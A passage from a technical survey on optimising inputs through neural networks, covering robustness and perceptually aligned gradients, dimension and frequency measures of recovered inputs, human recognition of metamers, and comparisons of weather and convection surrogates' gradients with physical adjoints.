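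Kaur and colleagues saw more coherent objects at every increase in noise, even though more noise made their classifier less accurate. They may have stopped before the decline, or the difference may arise because they examined images from completed searches. Srinivas and colleagues measured single gradients at real images. Their equality between $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ holds only for very small changes, so it explains the first steps of a search from a photograph better than the hundreds that follow, or any search that begins from noise. They also used gradients of raw scores, so a function shared by all the scores could in principle have affected the measured similarity.

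The link between robustness and alignment also holds in reverse, since training a classifier to have perceptually aligned gradients can make it more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers with an objective that directly promotes this alignment. The classifiers became significantly more robust to attacks on several datasets and architectures, and better alignment brought more robustness. Adding the objective also improved existing forms of adversarial training.

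The result fits Srinivas and colleagues' account, in which a gradient along the manifold and insensitivity to small off-manifold changes are the same property. A recognisable image from a search without a prior is therefore partly a measurement of robustness. Two classifiers could encode equally much about ostriches and yield very different pictures because one is more sensitive to speckle. Ganz and colleagues' result is further evidence that the link between robustness and aligned gradients is not peculiar to adversarial training, but it does not show that aligned gradients alone make a network safe from every attack.

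### Comparing targets within one robust network

By 2026, researchers were also using the test to find out which inputs a given network represents well. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) studied why a more robust "teacher" network sometimes produces a less robust "student" in adversarial distillation. In this method, a small student network learns to imitate the class probabilities of a robust teacher on adversarially perturbed images.

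Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. Under attack, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images, which Lee and Chung call unlearnable, and all 60 correctly classified another 21,899, which they call learnable. These categories depend on the network, since only 1,559 images were unlearnable for a much larger architecture.

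Lee and Chung then reconstructed images from the activations in a ResNet-18's second-to-last layer, starting from random noise and taking 5,000 steps with no prior beyond clipping the pixels. Learnable targets produced clear object shapes, while unlearnable targets produced high-frequency noise or distorted shapes. They conclude that the student can't extract meaningful robust features from the unlearnable images.

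This design uses the same network, layer and search settings for both groups, which avoids a problem with comparing ordinary and robust classifiers. A grid pattern or a poor step size would affect both groups. Some uncertainty remains because the targets were adversarially perturbed images. For an unlearnable target, the search may have been matching the activations of an image that had already fooled the network. Slower convergence could also produce noise. Comparing the final mismatch between the two groups would help rule that out.

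In a separate experiment that supports this diagnosis, Lee and Chung randomly shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a network again. Its robustness on test images followed almost the same course as with the correct labels, whereas shuffling the labels of equally many learnable images made it much worse. The network had evidently memorised the unlearnable images and learned little from them that generalised. In their account, a teacher that is confident about these images leads the student to memorise noise. Across five distillation methods, students of a confident teacher lost an average of 7.23 percentage points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, compared with 0.53 for students of an uncertain teacher.

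Robust training does not guarantee a recognisable image for every target. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues' robust network could reconstruct even images from unfamiliar classes, but Lee and Chung's failed to reconstruct some of its own training images. The difference could be due to Lee and Chung's smaller network, their tiny images or their perturbed targets.

### Checking whether a good predictor has useful gradients

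Asperti's *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* used the test to judge possible explanations of another network's behaviour. CLIP's embeddings of human and AI-generated paintings separate along the directions in which the embeddings vary most. To find out which visual properties were responsible, Asperti trained models to predict a painting's position along the first of these directions from scattering coefficients, which describe the strength of edges and textures at several scales and how the scales interact.

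He then optimised each painting through the predictor, passed the changed painting through CLIP, and measured how far its embedding had actually moved. The search limited how much each pixel could change, concentrated changes near edges, and penalised roughness and fine detail. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in position that the predictor explains. Movement is averaged over the AI-generated paintings.

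| Largest scale | $R^2$, linear | Movement, linear | $R^2$, neural network | Movement, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.33 | 0.016 | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| 16 pixels | 0.32 | 0.018 | 0.56 | 0.019 |
| 32 pixels | 0.35 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 0.016 |
| 64 pixels | 0.37 | 0.014 | 0.60 | 0.015 |

As the neural network's predictions improved, the paintings it produced moved less. Optimising through CLIP moved them by 0.079 on average, about four times as far as the best of these predictors did. Asperti concludes that a low prediction error does not show that a descriptor captures what CLIP responds to.

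One possible reason is that the paintings in the training data constrain a predictor's gradients only along the directions in which real paintings vary, while an optimiser also follows the gradients in off-manifold directions. A predictor may also rely on a property that only correlates with the one CLIP responds to, so that changing it has little effect on the embedding.

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion, though. The study calls many of its descriptors excellent predictors, but the best $R^2$ in these experiments was about 0.6, so none was close to a complete description. The movements also varied between paintings by about as much as their average size. The penalties on roughness and fine detail were the same for every predictor but may have restricted some more than others. The experiment does establish a useful check, since passing the optimised image through the original network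 shows whether the predictor's gradients carry over to that network.

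## Measuring the result instead of judging by eye

Kaur and colleagues judged their optimised images by eye, as many researchers do. Measurements make comparisons repeatable and can cover thousands of images. Researchers have measured the frequency spectrum of recovered inputs, the dimension of the set of inputs that a network accepts, and how often people or other networks recognise the result. Noise left over from the starting input can distort all of these measures.

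### Computing a frequency spectrum

A frequency spectrum shows how much of an image consists of coarse patterns and how much of fine ones.

1. Subtract the average from each colour channel and apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform.
2. Square the magnitude of each wave to get its power.
3. Group the waves into rings by their frequency $k$, the number of cycles that fit across the image, whatever their direction. Average the power within each ring.
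4. Average the results over many images, plot power against $k$ on logarithmic axes, and fit a straight line.

In natural images, power falls roughly as $1/k^2$, so the line has a slope of about −2. White noise, in which every pixel is independent, has a slope of 0. Muzellec and colleagues, among others, average magnitudes instead of powers, which halves the slope on these axes. Other studies add up the power in each ring instead of averaging it. A ring at frequency $k$ contains about $2\pi k$ waves, so adding raises the slope by 1, and white noise then appears to have more power at high frequencies.

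The same steps work for an input gradient, but an untrained copy of the network is a better reference there than photographs, because pooling and strides add high frequencies to the gradient even without training.

The spectrum leaves out phase, so it can't be used to tell whether an image contains an object. Randomising the phases of an ostrich photograph removes the ostrich but leaves the spectrum unchanged. Images made with MACO, a method from Fel and colleagues that holds the magnitudes fixed, have a natural spectrum whatever they show.

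### High-frequency does not mean adversarial

A pattern's frequency is a property of the pattern alone, but whether it is adversarial depends on how it affects the network. Leftover speckle that the network ignores is high-frequency but not adversarial. A faint change of shading across a whole image can be adversarial even though it is low-frequency.

In 2021, Maiya and colleagues measured networks' sensitivity to different frequencies by restricting adversarial attacks to chosen ones. At each step, they split the gradient into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform and set the rest to zero. CIFAR-10 networks were more sensitive to high frequencies, but adversarial training made them more sensitive to low ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, it made networks more robust across the spectrum without this reversal. The results were similar when they shrank the larger images, so they attribute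 the difference to the datasets rather than image size.

Later tests found that adversarial perturbations are not simply high-frequency, but their results differ on the role of the dataset. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) found perturbations concentrated in the same intermediate bands for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It measured how much each band of the image changed, which also depends on how much image content the band originally had. Maiya and colleagues measured which attacks succeeded, so the two results are not directly comparable. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that attacks on vision-language models were highly effective whether they were restricted to low or high frequencies.

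A spectrum can also correlate closely with robustness without explaining it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity, which makes them more robust. Networks were more robust when a larger share of their adversarial perturbations lay between 28 and 56 cycles per image, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They then trained other networks to rely on that band by scrambling the phases of all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. The perturbation spectra shifted as intended, but robustness fell. Pushing networks towards low frequencies shifted the spectra much further than brain matching had, but improved robustness only modestly. A more natural spectrum is therefore not enough to show that a network is more robust.

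### The dimension of the set a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured a whole set of recovered inputs instead of single images. For each class, the set contains every image that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they started from uniformly random pixels, raised the log-probability of the class by gradient ascent, clipped the pixels to the range from 0 to 1, and stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9. They used up to a million samples.

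They summarised the samples by their participation ratio, a soft count of the directions in which the samples vary. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its perpendicular main directions, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

For two directions with variances of 9 and 1, the participation ratio is $10^2/(81+1) = 1.22$, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. For variances of 5 and 5, it is $10^2/(25+25) = 2$.

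For an ordinary WideResNet with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio of the accepted inputs was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the accepted inputs and about 20 for photographs. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the threshold lowered to 0.8, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

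CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues accepted an image if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with that of a prompt. This is a strict threshold, since photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a simple matching prompt and white noise about 0.25. For prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was over 135,000. The ratio for a meaningless control string, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", was statistically indistinguishable from those of the real prompts, and all the samples looked like noise.

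They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The participation ratio fell as robustness rose, but even the most robust networks averaged about 250 across classes. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable samples, and only for the classes with the lowest participation ratios. In a network that was 71.07% accurate under attack, for example, the horse, dog and deer samples were recognisable, and their classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

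Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because each class fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to every class. They illustrate this with a filled ellipsoid of dimension $d$ in a space of dimension $D$. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right\}\right)^2$$

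where $R$ is a typical radius. For $D = 3{,}072$ and the radii they chose, this is about 500 when $d$ is small and about 50 when the ellipsoid has full dimension. They infer that networks can't become fully robust until the dimension of their classes comes down to that of human concepts.

### How much of the dimension is starting noise?

Much of the measured dimension for ordinary networks probably comes from the random starting images. Suppose a linear network accepts an image when $w^{T}x$ exceeds a threshold. The search changes each starting image only along $w$ and stops at the threshold. Apart from the effects of clipping, the samples keep all their random variation in the 3,071 directions perpendicular to $w$ and have none along $w$, so their participation ratio is 3,071. The ratio is the same whether $w$ is a picture of a cat or speckle. A participation ratio close to the maximum therefore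 shows that the network accepts images that keep most of their starting noise, but it doesn't show what the network has learned about cats.

One can also calculate what the starting noise would give on its own. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived how a limited sample lowers the participation ratio. When the data include every pixel, their approximation for $N$ samples reduces to

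$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{d_{\text{true}}}$$

The table applies this to a million images of pure noise:

| Network | Accepted inputs | Pure noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | About 3,060 | 3,063 | About 10 |
| CLIP, 32-by-32 images of a cat | 2,650 | 3,063 | 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Over 130,000 | 130,800 | About 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | Over 135,000 | 130,800 | About 20 |

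On this measure, the accepted inputs for the two ordinary classifiers are almost indistinguishable from untouched noise. Only the small CLIP images fall clearly below the noise value. The full-size CLIP figure is about 3% higher than the formula allows for a million samples, so the sample size or the approximation must be slightly off.

Two other results from Salvatore and colleagues support the same conclusion. For the networks with the highest participation ratios, the squared distance between the starting image and the accepted one approached zero, compared with about 512 between two random noise images. The ordinary networks' samples also had a flat power spectrum, like the random pixels they started from.

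The result would probably have been very different if the searches had started from photographs. Salvatore and colleagues ran such searches to compare distances, which were slightly shorter than from noise. If an ordinary network needs only a tiny change to accept a photograph of a truck as a cat, the accepted images will vary in almost the same ways as the original photographs. Their participation ratio would be close to that of the photographs, even with the same network and threshold.

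The comparison with photographs is also uneven because people recognise many images that are not clean photographs, but this probably explains little of the gap. Suppose photographs of cats vary equally in 10 directions and their pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every pixel raises the participation ratio from 10 to only about 27. But the noisy photographs vary in all 3,072 directions, so a low participation ratio doesn't mean that a set is confined to a few dimensions. This weakens the inference from the participation ratio to the volume of a class.

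The set of accepted images is nevertheless very large. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, measured its dimension without relying on how samples vary. They started from a photograph of another class, restricted the search to $d$ random directions from it, and found the smallest $d$ at which the search usually reached a probability of 50% for the target class. Two flat spaces generally meet once their dimensions add up to that of the whole space, here 3,072, so the accepted set has roughly $3{,}072 - d$ dimensions. The estimate exceeded 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class.

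In that study, however, better networks had a higher dimension. The dimension rose with the amount of training data, fell when the labels were random, and was higher in networks that were more robust to random noise and other common image corruptions. Salvatore and colleagues found the opposite trend for robustness to worst-case attacks. The measures and the kinds of robustness differ, so both trends can be true, but a high dimension is not a sign that a network has learned little.

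The fall in participation ratio from about 3,060 to 250 in robust networks is more informative than the high values for ordinary ones, because it shows that the search has to replace most of the starting noise in robust networks. The correlation with robustness is partly built in, since the search usually has to move further from any starting point when a network resists small changes. The correlation is also weak in the middle of the range. One network was 43.21% accurate under attack, yet its classes had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 and its samples were unrecognisable. A network can therefore be considerably robust and still have a very high participation ratio, and 18 networks can't establish that full robustness requires a low one.

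The result for the meaningless prompt shows that the high dimension does not depend on the content of the target, so the measurement can't measure how much information about bedrooms CLIP encodes. Fort and Whitaker's search through CLIP models used a different prior and produced recognisable scenes.

One can improve the measurement simply by subtracting the starting image from each result and computing the participation ratio of the changes, which reduces it from 3,071 to 1 in the linear example. If there are many targets, as in representation matching, one can run each target twice from independent starts. Chun and colleagues correct for noise by multiplying deviations from two trials instead of squaring those from one, so that noise unrelated between the trials averages out. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes a similar correction for a network's internal states, because noise spread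 evenly over all directions raises the participation ratio towards the full dimension.

### Asking people to recognise the result

Metamers are inputs that differ physically but cause the same response in some system. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) produced metamers of photographs and sounds for many layers of neural networks. They used representation matching, starting from white noise and using no prior.

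A metamer qualified only if, on three measures, its activations matched the original's far better than the activations of random pairs of training examples matched each other, and the network assigned both images to the same class. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories, where guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

For all ten standard image networks, people recognised metamers from early layers well, but did little better than chance with those from the last layers. The networks still recognised these last-layer metamers as well as they recognised photographs. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same pattern when people had to identify a word from a list of 793. Training without labels did not solve the problem, and neither did training on images with altered textures to make the network rely more on shape.

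Adversarial training made the metamers of image networks much more recognisable, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search on an ordinary AlexNet, an early image classifier, also helped, but less than adversarial training did. People still had trouble recognising metamers from the last layers of adversarially trained networks.

Robustness alone does not explain the improvement. Across 26 image networks, it correlated with recognisability at 0.73, but mostly because the adversarially trained networks differed from the rest as a group. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but the one that smoothed its activations before shrinking them had much more recognisable metamers, especially in intermediate layers.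 The shrinking steps that cause the grid patterns described by Herdt and colleagues may therefore also affect recognisability. These results make it less likely that robustness or a low participation ratio is enough for a network to produce recognisable images.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a network has learned anything. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that copied its input would pass perfectly, since its only metamer would be the original photograph. The faithful reconstructions that He and colleagues obtained from random weights illustrate the same problem. Giving people 16 fixed choices also inflates the scores, because they can often pick the right category for a badly distorted image.

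A layer that fails the test responds in the same way to a photograph and to an image that people can't recognise. The layer may still have information about the object, since the network classifies the metamer correctly. Some of people's difficulty may come from leftover starting noise, which the layer tolerates but which stops people from recognising the object. Feather and colleagues avoided priors because a prior would hide what the network tolerates. The search may also find some metamers more easily than others, which could distort comparisons between networks.

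### Passing the result to another network

A quicker test is to check whether a separately trained network recognises the target in the recovered input. Researchers have used this test on weather models and image classifiers. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the other networks in their study. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks.

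Across 219 layers of image networks and 144 layers of sound networks, how well other networks recognised the metamers correlated strongly with how well people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what makes a metamer unrecognisable is specific to the network that produced it. Researchers can therefore use other networks to help decide which results to show people.

Testing an optimised input on a second network can miss weaknesses that the two networks share, since many adversarial examples also fool separately trained networks. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of an image generator and produces perturbations that are mostly low-frequency and transfer strongly between architectures. Someone who checked only for high-frequency noise and for transfer could mistake such a perturbation for a meaningful feature. Testing on networks with different architectures,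 training data and training methods reduces this risk but does not remove it.

A failure to transfer can also be misleading, because noise left over from the starting input may stop the second network from recognising a real feature in the recovered input. To check this, one can add similar noise to ordinary photographs and see how often the second network still recognises them. If it fails on those too, its failure on the recovered input is not evidence against the feature.

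## Comparing gradients and recovered states with known physics

A network that imitates a physical simulation can be tested more strictly than an image classifier. People or other networks have to judge the images recovered from a classifier, because nobody can calculate the correct picture of an ostrich, for example. With a simulation, one can compare the network's input gradients with the simulation's own, number by number. One can also start the simulation, or a second model, from a recovered state and check whether it produces the forecast that the original network gave.

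### What an adjoint computes

A simulation advances a state $x_t$, such as the temperature and wind at every grid point, by applying the same step $F$ repeatedly, so that $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$. Let $Q(x_n)$ be a number calculated from the final state, such as the average temperature in one region. The adjoint finds the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the starting state by working backwards:

$$g_n = \nabla Q(x_n), \qquad g_t = F'(x_t)^{T} g_{t+1}$$

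Here $F'(x_t)$ is the Jacobian of one step, and $g_0$ is the gradient at the start. Errico's *What Is an Adjoint Model?* stresses that the adjoint method produces whole sensitivity fields directly and efficiently. For a simulation with 24,576 input values, one backward run replaces 24,576 runs that each perturb one value.

Backpropagation follows the same rule, with the network's step in place of $F$. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly that freezing the weights and backpropagating to the input gives the network's own adjoint. The network's gradient is then "physically meaningful", in a measurable sense, if it agrees with the gradient computed through $F$ for the same state and the same $Q$.

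A surrogate network, trained to imitate a simulation, can forecast accurately and still have the wrong gradient. Suppose that wind carries temperature one grid cell to the right per step. The temperature in cell 10 after three steps is then the present temperature in cell 7, so the adjoint gradient is 1 at cell 7 and 0 everywhere else. The surrogate might instead compute $x_6 - x_7 + x_8$, where $x_i$ is the present temperature in cell $i$. If the training data contain only temperature waves 40 cells long, $x_6 + x_8$ is always $1.975\,x_7$, so the surrogate's forecast is wrong by just 2.5%. But its gradient is 1 at cells 6 and 8, where it should be 0, and −1 at cell 7, where it should be 1.

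The adjoint describes only the response to small changes, so it becomes less useful over long forecasts of a chaotic system. It is also exact only for the simulation, which may misrepresent the real atmosphere or ocean.

### One gradient and a finished search

Comparing gradients with known physics requires one backward pass at a realistic state, so the result doesn't depend on a random start, step size or stopping rule. A search adds up hundreds of gradients and may end at a state unlike any in the training data, where nobody has checked the gradient.

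In the wind example, a search that starts from a blank state and aims for a temperature of 1 in cell 10 ends at $x_6 = \tfrac13$, $x_7 = -\tfrac13$ and $x_8 = \tfrac13$. The surrogate's forecast meets the target exactly, but the true wind would carry a temperature of $-\tfrac13$ into cell 10.

A wrong gradient is likely to produce a wrong recovered state, but even a correct gradient can produce one, because many starting states can lead to nearly the same forecast. Meteorologists met this problem long before neural networks, when they used physical adjoints to find changes to the starting state that would have improved a failed two-day forecast. Vonich and Hakim, reviewing that work, note that different error measures gave markedly different changes with similar improvements, and that the changes often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse.

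### Four surrogates of convection

Chen and colleagues compared surrogate gradients with a matched adjoint for Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a fluid layer heated from below and cooled from above forms rising plumes and rotating cells. They simulated it in two dimensions on a 128 by 64 grid, starting each run at rest with a small random temperature disturbance. They used 50 runs for training and 20 for testing. The surrogates were trained on the simulation's output, so the simulation's adjoint is the right reference for their gradients.

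Two of the four surrogates, FNO and AFNO, mix information across the grid through Fourier transforms, while the other two, the Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB, use attention. All four learned to predict the state 0.1 time units ahead, with the same data, loss and optimiser. They made longer forecasts by feeding their output back in. Over 100 steps, the average relative error stayed below about 0.12 for every surrogate.

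For the gradient comparison, $Q$ was the average temperature in a target region after 20 steps. Chen and colleagues computed its gradient with respect to the temperature and velocity fields at the start and at every step in between. For each field $q$, with surrogate gradient $\hat g_q$ and adjoint gradient $g_q$, they calculated

$$E_q = \frac{\|\hat g_q - g_q\|_2}{\|g_q\|_2}, \qquad C_q(t) = \frac{\langle \hat g_q(t),\, g_q(t)\rangle}{\|\hat g_q(t)\|_2\,\|g_q(t)\|_2}$$

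The relative error $E_q$ covers all grid points and times, and is 0 for perfect agreement. The cosine similarity $C_q$ compares patterns regardless of their overall size. It is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for opposite ones. $C_q$ is averaged over time, and temperature and velocity are then given equal weight in both measures.

| Surrogate | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative gradient error | Cosine similarity |
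|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | About 0.6 | About 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | Close to 2 | Near 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | About 1.4 | Near 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | Close to 2 | Near 0.3 |

The Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, and over the 20 steps it was nearly as accurate as IFactFormer-RB, but its gradients agreed with the adjoint no better than those of the worst forecaster. A coarser physical check such as the Nusselt number, which measures the total heat that convection transports, would not have revealed this. It ranked the surrogates somewhat differently from the field error, but as a single number it does not show which inputs matter.

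A relative error above 1 is worse than that of a gradient of zero everywhere, which would score exactly 1. If $r$ is the size of the surrogate's gradient divided by the size of the adjoint's, then the relative error $E$ and cosine similarity $C$ satisfy $E^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2rC$. Treating the averages as one typical case, $r$ is about 0.8 for IFactFormer-RB, 1.6 for AFNO and 2.1 for the other two. Gradients with $r$ above 1 were too large as well as poorly aligned, so an optimiser using them would overestimate the improvement from each step.

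In the adjoint's gradient field, the early temperature sensitivity formed a long band away from the target region, along the side of a plume that later drifted into the target. The velocity sensitivity formed an orderly pattern that showed how a push would move or bend the plume. Both contracted towards the target as the forecast time approached. IFactFormer-RB reproduced all of this. FNO recovered part of the band but added small-scale structure that was not in the adjoint's field. AFNO's gradients were in roughly the right area but were displaced and noisy. The Swin Transformer's field broke up into patches of mixed sign, and was too strong near the target and almost absent along the plume's path.

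Chen and colleagues tested whether the fragments in the gradient also matter for larger changes to the starting state. They ran the simulation and the surrogates from starting states with added perturbations of various sizes, and each surrogate's gradient closely predicted how its own forecast changed. The fragmented gradient therefore accurately described a surrogate that responds to perturbations incorrectly. Training on forecast error constrains these responses only indirectly, as in the wind example. Chen and colleagues suggest that some architectures preserve the path of a local disturbance better than others, but say that showing this would require controlled experiments.

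Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found a similar mismatch within a single network. They trained it on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions trace out two lobes and switch between them unpredictably. The correct derivatives can be calculated from these equations. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in states 0.25 time units ahead, but its gradients matched the correct derivatives worst inside the lobes, where its forecasts were best, and better in the unstable region between them.

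Their explanation is that errors hardly grow inside a lobe, so many wrong patterns of sensitivity still give a good forecast. Part of the trend may also come from how they measured agreement. In the unstable region one singular value is much larger than the others, so a network can get a high cosine similarity by learning only the corresponding direction.

### Checks without an adjoint

Most systems that researchers want to study have no trusted adjoint. Chen and colleagues therefore also examined CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. It takes 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields and predicts the average sea temperature anomaly in the Niño 3.4 region of the Pacific for the next 24 months. Chen and colleagues computed the gradient of this prediction for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and checked it in three ways.

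The researchers first checked whether the gradients were consistent across events. They averaged the gradients over the 11 events and kept only the grid points where the average differed significantly from zero. The pattern remained when they left out any one event, including the very strong ones of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16. La Niña events, the cold counterpart of El Niño, gave broadly the opposite pattern.

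They then changed the sea temperatures and winds in three regions along the patterns observed before each event. CTEFNet's prediction changed by nearly the amount the gradient implied.

The averaged gradient was consistent with two known mechanisms that influence El Niño. From about nine months ahead, a warmer eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds raised the prediction. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warming in the east weakens the trade winds and lets more warm water flow eastward. Cooling in the tropical North Atlantic also raised the prediction, which fits that region's known remote influence on the Pacific winds.

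The convection results show how informative each check is. The Swin Transformer would have passed the perturbation check because its gradient accurately predicted the network's own behaviour, even though the gradient's cosine similarity with the adjoint was only about 0.3. That check compares the gradient with the network, not with the ocean. Averaging over events and masking insignificant points removes noise that a search from a single state would follow. The match with known precursors is the only one of the three checks that involves physics, and Chen and colleagues describe it as consistency with established dynamics, not as validation. It is still evidence, since the network's training objective contains nothing specific to the Atlantic, but it can't show whether the strengths of the influences are right.

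### Evidence for and against physical gradients in weather models

Physical weather models have adjoints, but the few published comparisons reach different conclusions. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) studied Xynthia, a destructive cyclone that struck western Europe in February 2010. They used a neural weather model to compute the gradient of the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay, forecast 36 hours ahead, with respect to the starting atmosphere. The gradient patterns were very similar to those from the adjoint of a physical model. According to Higgs and colleagues, both showed the same narrow filament of moist air as the main driver of the storm, though the neural model's patterns were smoother.

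The match covers one storm and one forecast time. According to CW3E (2025), the research centre that led the study, the published maps use different colour scales and partly different variables, such as air temperature for one model and potential temperature for the other. The maps are therefore better evidence of agreement in pattern than in strength. Baño-Medina and colleagues also scaled perturbations to a realistic size and ran them forward, and the neural model's response closely resembled the physical model's.

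Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, examined GraphCast and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM combines a physical core with learned components. Data assimilation estimates the current state of the atmosphere from observations, and its most common form needs an adjoint. According to a summary by Higgs and colleagues, a later version of the work compared both models with a conventional one and found that GraphCast's gradients kept a spurious sensitivity at the location of the perturbation and lacked the expected structure upstream. They also overestimated the influence of moisture tenfold. NeuralGCM's gradients were noisy from one altitude to the next. The derivatives were numerically exact, so the errors came from what the models had learned.

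The two results are compatible because they concern different networks and different weather. Chen and colleagues also point out that such comparisons use a physical model with its own resolution, variables and equations, so some of the disagreement may not come from what the neural model learned. Their matched convection benchmark avoids this problem but is much simpler than the atmosphere.

Laloyaux and colleagues had no adjoint to compare with, because their network, GraphDOP, learns directly from satellite and weather-station measurements. They examined which satellite readings influenced the forecast of surface pressure in Ireland during a storm in November 2022. For a forecast one day ahead, the influential readings lay slightly to the west, where the storm was then. For two and three days ahead, they lay further west, around the low-pressure systems of those days. In a second case,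 a temperature forecast for the remote Kerguelen islands, the sensitivities were weak after 1,500 training iterations and formed a clear upwind pattern after 50,000. That comparison works as a control because the training differed while the architecture stayed the same.

Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, looked for the patterns that Pangu-Weather amplifies most. Their method needs no derivatives. They add a small pattern $v$ to a weather state $x$, run a 24-hour forecast $M$, and subtract the forecast from the unchanged state. The difference

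$$M(x + hv) - M(x) \approx h\,M'(x)\,v$$

shows how the pattern has evolved. They make it perpendicular to the earlier patterns, use it as the next perturbation, and after several rounds calculate the leading singular vectors from the small matrix they have built up. Although they began with random noise, they obtained large-scale patterns that depended on the current weather and grew from the beginning of the forecast.

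This differs from classifiers, whose most sensitive directions are often adversarial. But the method could miss such directions. After the first round, every pattern it tests comes from the difference between two forecasts, and Pangu-Weather's forecasts are smooth. It might therefore never test a speckled input pattern that would greatly change the forecast but that the model doesn't produce itself. Backpropagation would find that pattern because it works from the output back to the input.

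### Searching for a better starting state

Vonich and Hakim ran complete searches for changes to the starting atmosphere that would reduce GraphCast's ten-day forecast error. Their version of GraphCast has a one-degree grid and takes two atmospheric states six hours apart as input, and the searches could change both. All 732 searches reduced the error, by an average of 86% and a range of 77% to 91%.

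They give several reasons to think the result is not an adversarial attack on GraphCast. One is that attacks maximise the loss while their search minimises it, but this is weak because the attacks of Szegedy and colleagues also steered the output towards a chosen target. A better reason is that the search had to match 56 successive weather states by changing only two, whereas an attack on an image classifier can change the whole image to match a target that contains far fewer numbers.

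Vonich and Hakim also point out that the average change strengthened the Hadley circulation, with warmer, moister air along the tropical rain belt and drier subtropics. Independent weather-balloon measurements suggest that this corrects a real error in the ERA5 reconstruction, which appears to underestimate the high-altitude flow out of the tropics. The changes were about as large as typical errors in such reconstructions.

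When Vonich and Hakim added only the average change to the starting states, the error fell by just 1% to 2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the part of the change that differed from case to case. Averaging 732 fields shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 27, so the average can be smooth even if the individual changes are noisy. The variation between cases also contained a faint web that followed the triangular mesh inside GraphCast, much like the grid patterns that strided convolutions leave in images.

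When Pangu-Weather, which has a different architecture and a finer grid, started from the recovered states, its improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts became worse. The comparison puts the recovered states at some disadvantage, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times, takes no vertical wind or rainfall as input, and needed the states interpolated to its grid. Even so, Vonich and Hakim conclude that the search corrected errors specific to GraphCast as well as errors in ERA5.

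An earlier study by the same group examined a single heatwave, in June 2021, and found that the two models improved by similar amounts. The group inferred that errors specific to GraphCast were not critical, but results from the larger sample overturned this inference.

### Why damping leaves noise behind

In their November 2026 study, Vonich and Hakim trace the small-scale noise in the recovered states to damping inside the weather model. Suppose a noise pattern of size $c$ in the starting state shrinks to $sc$ in the first six-hour step. Its contribution to the squared error is proportional to $s^2c^2$, and the gradient of that contribution with respect to $c$ is proportional to $s^2c$. With $s = 0.01$, the noise adds a ten-thousandth as much to the squared error as a pattern of the same size that didn't shrink. In the linear account of the search, such a pattern is a direction with a small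 singular value.

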